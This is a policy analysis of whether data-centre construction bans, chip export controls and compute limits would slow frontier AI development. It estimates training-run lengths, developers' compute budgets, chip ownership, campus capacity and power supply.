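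Pure DC applied for the towers' building permit in December 2019, more than two years before the national ban existed, so it did not design them to avoid the ban. But other developers could copy the design. At 45 MW per hectare, a 10-hectare site could have a 450 MW connection, enough for around 450,000 H100-equivalents, without breaking the national rule. The government acknowledged in its explanatory note that multi-storey data centres can combine a large connection with a small footprint, and left them to provinces and municipalities. After the dispute over the Amsterdam towers, parliament asked for tougher rules, and the government agreed to study whether it needs them.

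A Dutch developer who stays below the area threshold must still find electricity. In much of the country the grid is so congested that companies have to queue for capacity. Since 2024, housing and other social needs have had priority in the queue, and commercial data centres have not. The Amsterdam towers avoided the queue too, because they had contracted for their capacity before it began.

### From local pauses to a national ban

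The Singaporean, Irish and Dutch limits applied only to new projects. S.4214, the moratorium bill in the US Senate, would also stop work on half-built sites, so it would take effect much sooner. Such a clause would prevent projects such as Google's Singapore data centre, which opened in 2022, and the seven Dutch projects.

Companies could also build elsewhere. A developer turned away in Singapore could build in Johor and still serve Singaporean customers, and one turned away in most of the Netherlands could try Middenmeer. An American company under a national ban would have to go abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that training depends much less on location than answering users does, because nobody is waiting for an instant reply. Training could therefore move further than the ordinary cloud computing that went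 to Johor, for example to the Gulf states, which have cheap energy and money to invest. But unlike a move from Singapore to Malaysia in 2020, a move that involves exporting a large stock of advanced American chips may now require a US licence, which the government could refuse in order to enforce its ban.

Singapore's data centres in 2021 had less capacity combined than Colossus 2 alone has now. Judge (2026), in *New York's data center pause may set a global precedent*, points out that Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin adopted their pauses before the era of AI megaprojects. Companies were then choosing where to put cloud services, and a delay of two or three years was an inconvenience. A developer racing to build the best AI model would lose far more from the same delay and would spend more to avoid it.

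The three cases provide little evidence about armed forces, because the disputed data centres were commercial. A ministry of defence that wanted its own site would have had legal powers and land that Meta lacked in Zeewolde.

### US chip controls on China

Unlike a building pause, chip controls let a Chinese company build as many data centres as it likes but make it hard to fill them with the best chips. The Chinese government also wants its companies to overcome the controls and supports them with money and contracts, whereas a government imposing a domestic moratorium would be trying to hold its own companies back. Companies would therefore probably be less able to get round limits set by their own government than China's experience suggests.

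Chinese state and military bodies faced an earlier version of these controls. In 2015 the United States refused to let Intel supply processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, a supercomputer designed by the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. The university designed a replacement chip, the Matrix-2000, and by 2018 the upgraded machine reached 61 petaflops (61 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) on the standard test for the TOP500 supercomputer ranking, up from 34. Another state institute built Sunway TaihuLight with Chinese-designed processors, and it led the same ranking from 2016 to 2018. A defence laboratory can evidently replace a foreign chip if the state is willing to pay. But these were single machines for scientific work, and frontier AI needs hundreds of thousands of chips.

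The United States extended its controls to AI chips in general in October 2022. Nvidia responded with slower versions for China, including the H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A year later the United States blocked those too. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the developer DeepSeek, had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for its own use before the controls began. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or just under two months.

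DeepSeek's machines would have needed only about 3 MW, less than almost any construction limit covers. With 37 billion active parameters (the learned numbers used for each piece of text) and 14.8 trillion pieces of training text, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per piece gives

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek's V3 is good evidence that a small private cluster can produce a strong model, but it was not at the frontier. Grok 4, which appeared seven months later, took about 150 times as much computing power to train. DeepSeek's figures for V3 also leave out its earlier research and experiments, and the company could learn from the published work of developers with far more computing power.

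Chinese companies have since obtained chips in several ways. Huawei designs its own, the Ascend series. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Allen (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that, despite the controls, Huawei had also obtained more than two million Ascend processor dies made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, enough for about a million finished chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000.

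These supplies have left China well behind in total computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that China had about 15% of the performance of the world's known AI clusters in March 2025, against about 75% for the United States. The data covered only a tenth to a fifth of all such computing, and Chinese owners have good reason to hide theirs, so the real share could be quite different. The gap between models has been narrower than the gap in computing. Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (ranging from four to 14). That comparison excludes the stronger models that American developers have not released.

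It is harder to tell how much the Chinese armed forces have built. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022) examined public purchasing records from 2020 and identified 97 AI chips in military contracts, nearly all of them American designs. In January 2024 Reuters found tenders showing that military bodies and state universities had bought banned Nvidia chips, usually a handful at a time. Purchases this small would be enough to run models or do modest research, but not to train frontier models. However, secret purchases would not appear in public tenders, and the armed forces could also use Chinese companies' computing power.

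Renting abroad has been another important source of computing power. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company that hopes for looser rules has a motive to exaggerate the harm in such a forecast. If the forecast is right, Moonshot could carry on with computing power inside China, but it would release major models half as often and fall further behind its American competitors.

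## How much computing power does frontier AI development need?

In about a month, a 100 MW site could complete a training run as large as those behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Staying at the frontier takes far more computing power, because developers use most of theirs for experiments, other research and serving customers. Anthropic's accounts suggest that its research and training used between 450 and 900 MW in the first half of 2026. Better methods keep reducing the computation needed for any given result, which helps the owner of a small site match today's models but also helps the developers who are ahead.

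### The length of one training run

The time a run takes depends on its size, the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieve in practice. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the formula is

training days = total FLOP ÷ (chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved × 86,400).

Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia H100s. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, half its 8-bit speed. Suppose the chips achieve 40% of that and each needs 1 kW, the usual rule of thumb. A 20 MW site then has 20,000 chips, and the run takes

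10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 145 days.

Colossus 2, which has newer chips, has about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, excluding cooling. The table applies that ratio to the same run and to one ten times larger.

| Power for computing | 10²⁶ FLOP at 1,000 H100s per MW | 10²⁶ FLOP at Colossus 2's ratio | 10²⁷ FLOP at Colossus 2's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 145 days | 121 days | 3.3 years |
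| 50 MW | 58 days | 48 days | 1.3 years |
| 100 MW | 29 days | 24 days | 241 days |
| 1 GW | 3 days | 2.4 days | 24 days |

These times depend heavily on the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for the main part of training on H800s, Nvidia's H100 variant for China. At 15%, the 20 MW site would need more than a year. With 8-bit arithmetic, which has a higher peak speed, it would need 96 days at 30% of that peak. A 1 GW site would probably take longer than three days, because chips in larger clusters spend more time exchanging data and recovering from faults.

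### The size of today's runs

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Many used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the totals include the later stages of training.

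A 20 MW site is too small to fall under the construction limits in force in New York and Montgomery County, yet it could have trained one of these models in about five months if its owner had the chips and Anthropic's methods. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), so another developer might need more computation for the same result.

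Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, but the exceptions may be the strongest ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. He suggested 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5, which would take 87 days at 100 MW of H100s and well over a year at 20 MW. He guessed 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a still larger model that Anthropic has put off training until January 2027. A 20 MW site would need about six years to train it. Nesov's figures for the larger models could be too high, because he works partly from Anthropic's prices and had to cut his estimates for the smaller Opus models after Kaplan's disclosure.

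The disclosure weakens any rule that applies only above 10²⁶ operations, such as California's SB 53, because a developer can now make a leading model without reaching the threshold. McCandlish said Anthropic had treated 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026.

### Where the rest of the computing goes

Anthropic's filing for its planned stock market listing gives the best recent breakdown of how a frontier developer uses its computing power. Tom's Hardware derived these figures from it in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

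| Spending on computing and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

At least 66% of the 2026 spending therefore went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't say how much of that paid for final training runs, but the share was probably small. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% of peak. It would cost $100 million to $210 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume for H800s. The $5.93 billion could have paid for at least 28 such runs in six months, and perhaps up to 57.

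At the same prices, $5.93 billion would rent between 450,000 and 910,000 H100-class chips for the half-year, which gives the estimate of 450 to 900 MW. This estimate is rough because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip on long contracts with their own prices, and the $5.93 billion includes some infrastructure other than chips.

Developers use much of this computing power to generate synthetic training data and run experiments. Researchers test an idea on small models, repeat the test on larger ones to see whether the benefit lasts, and discard most of the ideas they try.

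Reinforcement learning takes a growing share of computing power. In this stage a model attempts many problems, such as coding tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. Generating the attempts is a form of inference, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning runs at 5 to 20% of peak speed in one part of their analysis and at 1 to 10% in another. If half of a 10²⁶ FLOP run were reinforcement learning at 10% of peak, the 20 MW site would need 362 days instead of 145.

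Developers also use their own models to do research. Anthropic had more than 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Safety monitoring used 6 to 12% of its computing resources, depending on the type of research. Those figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers regularly publish how they allocate their computing power.

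Going by OpenAI's 2024 accounts, final training runs took about a tenth of its spending on research computing that year. A much smaller frontier developer that kept to this proportion and trained one 10²⁶ FLOP model a year would need about 80 MW of H100s, running all year, for research and training. If it also served customers, with the same ratio of customer to research computing as Anthropic, it would need about 120 MW. A company trying to match a 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP model would need three times as much.

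Large training runs also use chips that a developer needs for other work. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of them for three months. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You called that prospect "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI needed the chips for users and experiments. By the end of 2025 the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so the same run would have taken roughly 15% of them. Epoch AI notes that the size of training runs has grown more slowly than the computing power available for them, which leaves developers room for much larger runs later.

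### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method, such as better model designs, cleaner data or more efficient training, that let developers reach the same result with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. A single test cannot compare models that are years apart, because the older ones fail nearly every question or the newer ones answer nearly all of them correctly. The paper therefore links many tests to place models and tests on a common scale.

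If that continues, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The 20 MW site's 145-day run would shrink to 24 days and then to four.

The owner of a small site would still have to catch up with larger developers, which can use the same improvements to keep advancing. The sixfold figure is also for repeating a result that somebody has already shown to be possible. Small developers do gain a lot from following others. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones, about twice as far as they are now, if they could not learn from American models and methods. One way to learn from them is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges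 from Claude in this way.

Researchers disagree about how much computing power it takes to find better methods. Some think that good ideas matter most and that AI will soon supply many of them. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers some support. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the previous year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

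The opposing view is that an idea is worth little until somebody has tested it at scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more computing power to test their ideas, and that METR's estimate gives AI the credit for both. Allowing for the extra computing reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

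software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

In this model, doubling both labour and computing power doubles the speed of algorithmic progress. Doubling labour alone, for instance by adding AI researchers, raises it by only 46%, and halving computing power alone cuts it by 27%. These percentages depend on the equation's exponents, which are assumptions, although Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation. If the model is roughly right, limiting computing power also slows algorithmic progress, but less than proportionally.

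Using AI agents as researchers to make up for a shortage of computing power also uses computing power, because the agents run on the same chips as the experiments. A developer with a fixed number of chips must take some away from experiments whenever it adds agents to design them.

### The argument from existing data centres

Critics of construction bans point out that developers already have enough data centres to make much more capable models. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants an international prohibition on superintelligence, opposes a US ban on new data centres partly for this reason. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that companies that cannot build will put their money and talent into better algorithms or move abroad. As algorithms improve, they argue, existing sites could run increasingly powerful models, potentially including superintelligence,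 "without a single new facility being built".

As evidence, Leahy and Alfour cite a comparison by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which the cost of training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell from about $43,000 to $73 over about seven years. That is a fall of almost 600-fold, or roughly 2.5-fold a year, and part of it came from cheaper hardware. This is much slower than the sixfold estimate, though GPT-2 is small and may be a poor guide to larger models.

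Kaplan's comparison of models with similar foundations is better evidence for the argument. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and developers measure success by its prediction error, or loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on a general index of capability rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal losses but scored 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce large gains without a better base model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that training after pretraining could alone turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher.

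A ban on building data centres would not stop frontier development. Anthropic's research computing is already several times the roughly 80 MW that one 10²⁶ FLOP model a year would require, and a ban would leave it in place. Companies could also add faster chips to their existing buildings, unless the law prohibits upgrades, as S.4214 appears to.

### How much a freeze would slow developers

A ban could slow development considerably, though it would not stop it. No developer has had to work with a fixed stock of chips in recent years. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

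A rough calculation shows how much of the growth a freeze might remove. Suppose that better algorithms cut the required computation sixfold a year, and that training runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year, a pace that You called ambitious but perhaps feasible. Together they make training 30 times more effective each year. With training runs frozen, only the sixfold gain remains. AI capability tends to rise by similar steps for each multiplication of computing power, so the fair comparison is between logarithms:

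log 6 ÷ log 30 ≈ 0.53.

If a developer's computing stopped growing, its progress would continue at about half its former speed, or more slowly if algorithmic research depends on computing in the way that Tadepalli's model assumes. Under that model, if research computing stayed flat for a year in which it would otherwise have tripled, software progress would be running at 61% of the expected speed by the end of the year. That is the difference between a sixfold annual gain and a threefold one, and it would reduce overall progress to about a third of its former speed. To make up the difference, the developer would need about two and a half times as much research labour, which AI agents could provide only by using some of its fixed supply of chips.

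Both results assume that the gains from scale and from algorithms multiply, and they leave out the separate effect of reinforcement learning. They also show why a one-off cut does less damage than a lasting freeze. ChinaTalk argues that American developers could give up a large share of their computing and fall behind less than people expect, because each step in capability needs several times more computing power. With a combined gain of 30-fold a year, losing half the computing available for a training run would set a developer back about two and a half months, and losing 90% would set it back eight months. These figures ignore the experiments the developer would also have to give up.

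Developers might recover some of the lost progress when a limit ends. Larsen and colleagues analyse a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to cap how well base models predict text. They conclude that a cap would slow development, but developers would accumulate discoveries they could not use until the cap was lifted or broken, and could then advance very quickly. They still favour the cap because the benefit of the extra time may outweigh the harm from the later acceleration. A construction ban should leave a smaller backlog, because developers could apply new algorithms immediately in their existing data centres and would need time to build new ones after the ban.

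A freeze would also force developers to choose between research and customers. Anthropic says in its filing that demand has consistently exceeded its computing power, and it treats its chips as a single pool for all its work. Its cost of serving paying customers rose 2.3-fold in the year to the first half of 2026. If that cost rose 2.3-fold again while total spending stayed at $8.95 billion and the cost of free access did not change, the share left for training, research and internal use would fall from 66% to about 32%.

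More efficient models would make the choice easier. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. The company could also raise prices or turn customers away. But customers brought in $16.3 billion of revenue in those six months, and a developer that turns away too many will struggle to pay for its research.

The richest developers might avoid the choice for a while by taking over other companies' computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In a shortage they could outbid many other users, and Anthropic already buys short-term capacity at higher prices when demand exceeds its supply. If the five had used 40% of the total and then acquired all the rest, their computing power would have grown 2.5-fold, less than the increase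 OpenAI budgeted for 2026 alone.

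## How much could companies supply from their own sites?

The largest American technology companies own enough AI chips, and have enough half-finished sites, to keep developing frontier AI through a national construction freeze. If the freeze stopped only new sites, they could go on adding computing power until about 2028, and some of them for longer. If it also stopped extensions and upgrades, computing power inside the country would stop growing at once, though Google and Meta could still move chips to AI research from their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on the companies they rent from.

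### Who owns the chips

According to Epoch AI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates Google's total at about 5 million H100-equivalents, nearly 4 million of them in its own TPU chips.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total | Main uses |
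|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% | Its own AI lab, search and advertising, cloud customers |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% | Cloud customers such as OpenAI, its own products |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | 12% | Cloud customers such as Anthropic |
| Meta | About 2.3 million | 11% | Its own AI lab, choosing posts and advertisements |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% | Cloud customers such as OpenAI |
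| All Chinese companies | About 1.1 million | Just over 5% | Their own AI work and cloud customers |
| Everyone else | About 4.8 million | 24% | SpaceXAI, specialist cloud companies, smaller owners |

These shares are based on a total of 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to specific companies. It attributes another 1.1 million to Chinese companies as a group, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of small and unknown owners. This last group matters more for enforcing an agreement than for judging what the big companies could do.

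The figures are rough. Nvidia doesn't publish a list of its buyers, so Epoch AI infers their shares from Nvidia's earnings statements, analysts' estimates and the buyers' own capital spending. H100-equivalents measure peak speed, which is a poor guide to how well a chip does a particular job. The totals count all chips sold, including those not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

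They have also quickly become outdated. Colossus 2 alone gained almost 1.2 million H100-equivalents between January and late November 2026. Epoch AI expected the world's stock to roughly triple over the year, which would bring it to about 60 million.

### Owners and renters

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are middle estimates, and some are very uncertain. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

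Google and Meta have chips they could redirect to their AI labs. DeepMind used about a third of the chips Google owned, and Meta's lab used less than half of Meta's. Google assigns about half of its AI computing to cloud customers and uses some of the rest for search and advertising. In a shortage, Google could give DeepMind more, but it would lose revenue from its other businesses.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no such reserve. A pause on construction wouldn't take away the machines they already rent, but they would have to compete for a supply that had stopped growing, and several of the companies they rent from also develop AI models. Anthropic rents Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI, paying up to $15 billion a year for the two. When a contract like that ends, the owner can keep the chips for itself or raise the price. Anthropic also planned to buy a large number of Google's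 TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI, but it would still need buildings to put them in.

At some sites the builder, the chip owner and the user are three different companies. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe constructed the buildings, Oracle owns the chips inside them, and OpenAI uses the chips. Oracle leases its data centres and spends most of its capital on computing equipment. If a freeze stopped Crusoe from building, Oracle would have nowhere to install more chips for OpenAI to rent.

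### Five large campuses

The table shows power used for computing, excluding cooling. It combines Epoch AI's database as of late November 2026 with the planned sizes in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and its pages on individual sites. About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Campus | Chip owner | Users | Running | Planned |
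|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, the coding company Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW in early 2027 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | OpenAI dropped a plan to reach 2.1 GW |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | Under construction | 1,632 MW in early 2028 |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | None in July 2026 | 1,400 MW |

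xAI, now SpaceXAI, has built fastest. It finished Colossus 1 in 122 days by converting a closed Electrolux factory, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing to the end of February 2025 and the first 239 MW of computing to October, less than eight months later. Bisnow thought a gigawatt might be possible three months after the first 200 MW. In the event the site was still at 239 MW in January and reached 946 MW only in June 2026. That is slower than predicted but still remarkable: Epoch AI found in November 2025 that the sites it tracked took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to a full gigawatt, cooling included.

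In Abilene, OpenAI had the first 147 MW running after 13 months. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that when OpenAI dropped the planned expansion there and moved the capacity to other locations, Microsoft agreed with Crusoe to take a 900 MW site next door.

Meta's Hyperion project shows how much a company can expand its plans for a single site. Meta announced it in December 2024 as a $10 billion project (Fortune, 2026). It has since committed more than $50 billion and plans to expand the campus to 5 GW of computing, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. That is about three times the capacity Epoch AI projects for early 2028.

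### The cost of a gigawatt

A gigawatt of computing, with the buildings and equipment to run it, costs about $38 billion. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion when it had 946 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gives $31.2 billion for 824 MW, and its *Meta Hyperion* (2026) gives $61.8 billion for the planned 1,632 MW. The three estimates give almost exactly the same price per gigawatt, but they probably share similar assumptions, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The price is between $27 billion and $32 billion per gigawatt of total power, which includes cooling.

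Companies' announcements can make these sites look much cheaper than they are. Meta's $50 billion for 5 GW works out to only $10 billion per gigawatt, which probably excludes most of the chips. Computing equipment makes up the large majority of an AI data centre's capital cost, and it usually arrives near the end of construction. A freeze that took effect after the buildings were up but before the equipment arrived would therefore strand less money than the site's full cost.

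### Why companies pay for speed

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that a year's delay costs the owner of a 100 MW data centre in the United States about $550 million, or about 5.5% of the site's total value of roughly $10 billion. *The Compute Coalition*, their study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, models the costs and revenues of such a site over 12 years in ten countries.

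The figure is this low, even though the site earns nearly $200 million a month when it opens, because a delay postpones most of the revenue instead of destroying it and the owner also pays for the chips later. The model leaves out the months in which competitors train better models, a loss that a frontier developer would care about more.

Other costs matter less:

| Change to a 100 MW site in the United States | Loss of value over its life |
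|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | About $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |

A company should therefore be willing to pay double for electricity if it can open a year sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that their model relies on public data and debatable assumptions, and that its trends are more reliable than any single figure. They estimate that getting from project approval to running chips typically takes 24 months in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude the time spent finding land and getting the first planning permissions.

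These figures also help explain why companies fight moratoriums in court or move to the next county rather than wait. At the same rate, a year's pause at a 1 GW site would cost about $5.5 billion.

### What holds back further building

Grid connections are the slowest part in much of the country. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, puts the queue at roughly five years and treats it as the binding constraint. The figure comes from research on power plants waiting to join the grid, so it measures the delay in adding new supply. A data centre may get a connection sooner, but only if the utility has power to sell. Large transformers, which step the voltage down for the site, often take two years or more to arrive.

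Chips are the next limit. TSMC has 90% of the market for advanced chip packaging, so a company can't get many more chips than planned by offering more money, unless it takes them from another buyer. Competition for finished machines is already strong. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% in 2026.

Construction also requires electricians, pipefitters and engineers in places where few of them live. Louisiana expects Hyperion to support 7,500 construction jobs in a rural parish, and several projects of that size are competing for the same workers.

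Local opposition adds to the delays. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) cites a Data Center Watch count of at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. SemiAnalysis expected moratoriums to delay only three projects, but the two counts measure different things, since opponents can also stop a project at a zoning hearing in a county that has no moratorium.

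Money has not yet been the main obstacle. America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion in 2026. If all of it went on sites like these, at $38 billion per GW, it would buy about 18 GW. But according to summaries in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five largest companies' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings. A separate Epoch AI study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate barrier. It could become one within a few years, because once the leading developers have taken over most of the world's computing supply, quadrupling their computing every year would require total spending to more than double annually, from a base of about $1 trillion.

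### Making power on site

Companies that can't wait for the grid make their own electricity, usually from natural gas. Entergy, the utility that serves Hyperion, planned three gas plants for the project with a combined output of about 2.3 GW. Their planned cost was about $3 billion, or roughly $1.3 billion per gigawatt. A private plant could cost twice as much per gigawatt and still be worth building if it let a 1 GW data centre open a year early, since that year is worth about $5.5 billion. That would be true even if the owner scrapped the plant once the grid connection arrived.

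A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. The most efficient plants also use the leftover heat to make steam for a second turbine, but they take years to build. By 2025 the main manufacturers also had several years of orders to fill for the largest machines. Data centre developers have turned to smaller turbines, some of which arrive on trailers and can start generating power within months. These burn more fuel for the same amount of electricity, but the owners can tolerate that because electricity generally costs an American AI data centre less than 10% of its revenue.

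The supply of small turbines is limited too. SemiAnalysis found seven 35 MW turbines at xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and traced them to a rental company, Solaris Energy Infrastructure. Solaris owned about 600 MW of turbines, and around 400 MW of that served xAI. xAI also accounted for two-thirds of the 1,700 MW in Solaris's order book, and the two companies set up a joint venture to own 900 MW. Because xAI had taken most of Solaris's fleet, a dozen other developers could not have done the same thing as quickly.

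Gas engines are large versions of the piston engine in a lorry. Each produces only a few megawatts, or about 20 at most, so a site needs many, but the owner can add them one at a time and lose little power if one fails. Mobile generators from VoltaGrid supplied Colossus 1's first power. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, the data centre was running in September 2024, four months after the first generators arrived.

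Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit much less of the nitrogen oxides that cause smog, which makes an air permit easier to get. Like engines, they come in small units that suppliers can deliver within months. They cost more than turbines for the same output, and few factories make them.

Nuclear power will come too late to matter in a freeze during the next few years. The two newest American reactors, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, took more than a decade to build and cost over $30 billion for about 2.2 GW. Google has a contract with Kairos Power for smaller reactors, with the first planned for 2030. Microsoft's agreement to revive a reactor at Three Mile Island will add supply sooner, but Microsoft will still depend on the public grid to deliver that power.

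To generate power on site, a data centre's owner needs a gas pipeline with spare capacity and enough backup generators to keep going during repairs. Colossus 2 also has a large battery facility. Batteries help because thousands of chips working on one training run speed up and pause together, and the sudden changes in demand strain generators.

Waiting for an air permit can cancel out the time saved. xAI had permission for 15 turbines at Colossus 1, but aerial photographs showed as many as 35. Epoch AI thinks the company may have chosen Mississippi for the Colossus 2 turbines to get faster approval, but the lawsuit over them shows the risk of starting before the permits are settled.

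Many companies use their own generators only until they can get enough power from the grid. Colossus 1 began on mobile generators and now appears to have 300 MW from the grid. Abilene uses both its own generators and the grid. A company that plans to avoid regulators altogether would have to generate all its own power permanently, without a utility as backup.

### A freeze on new sites only

If a federal law banned new AI data centres from January 2027 but let companies finish, extend and re-equip any site where building had begun, very little would change for the first two years. The five largest campuses that Epoch AI expects by 2028 are Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, New Carlisle, a Stargate site in New Mexico, Hyperion and Colossus 2. Together they would have 9.1 GW, of which New Carlisle and Colossus 2 already provide 2.3 GW, leaving up to 6.8 GW to add. With chips as efficient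 as those Epoch AI expects at Hyperion, that extra capacity could power around 17 million H100-equivalents, not far short of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

Meta would be among the best placed, because it could expand Hyperion from 1.6 GW towards 5 GW. Even at a gigawatt a year, roughly the recent pace at Colossus 2, reaching 5 GW would take until about 2031. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could also extend their campuses wherever they had land and power. SpaceXAI has only about 285 MW left to build in its known plans for Colossus 2.

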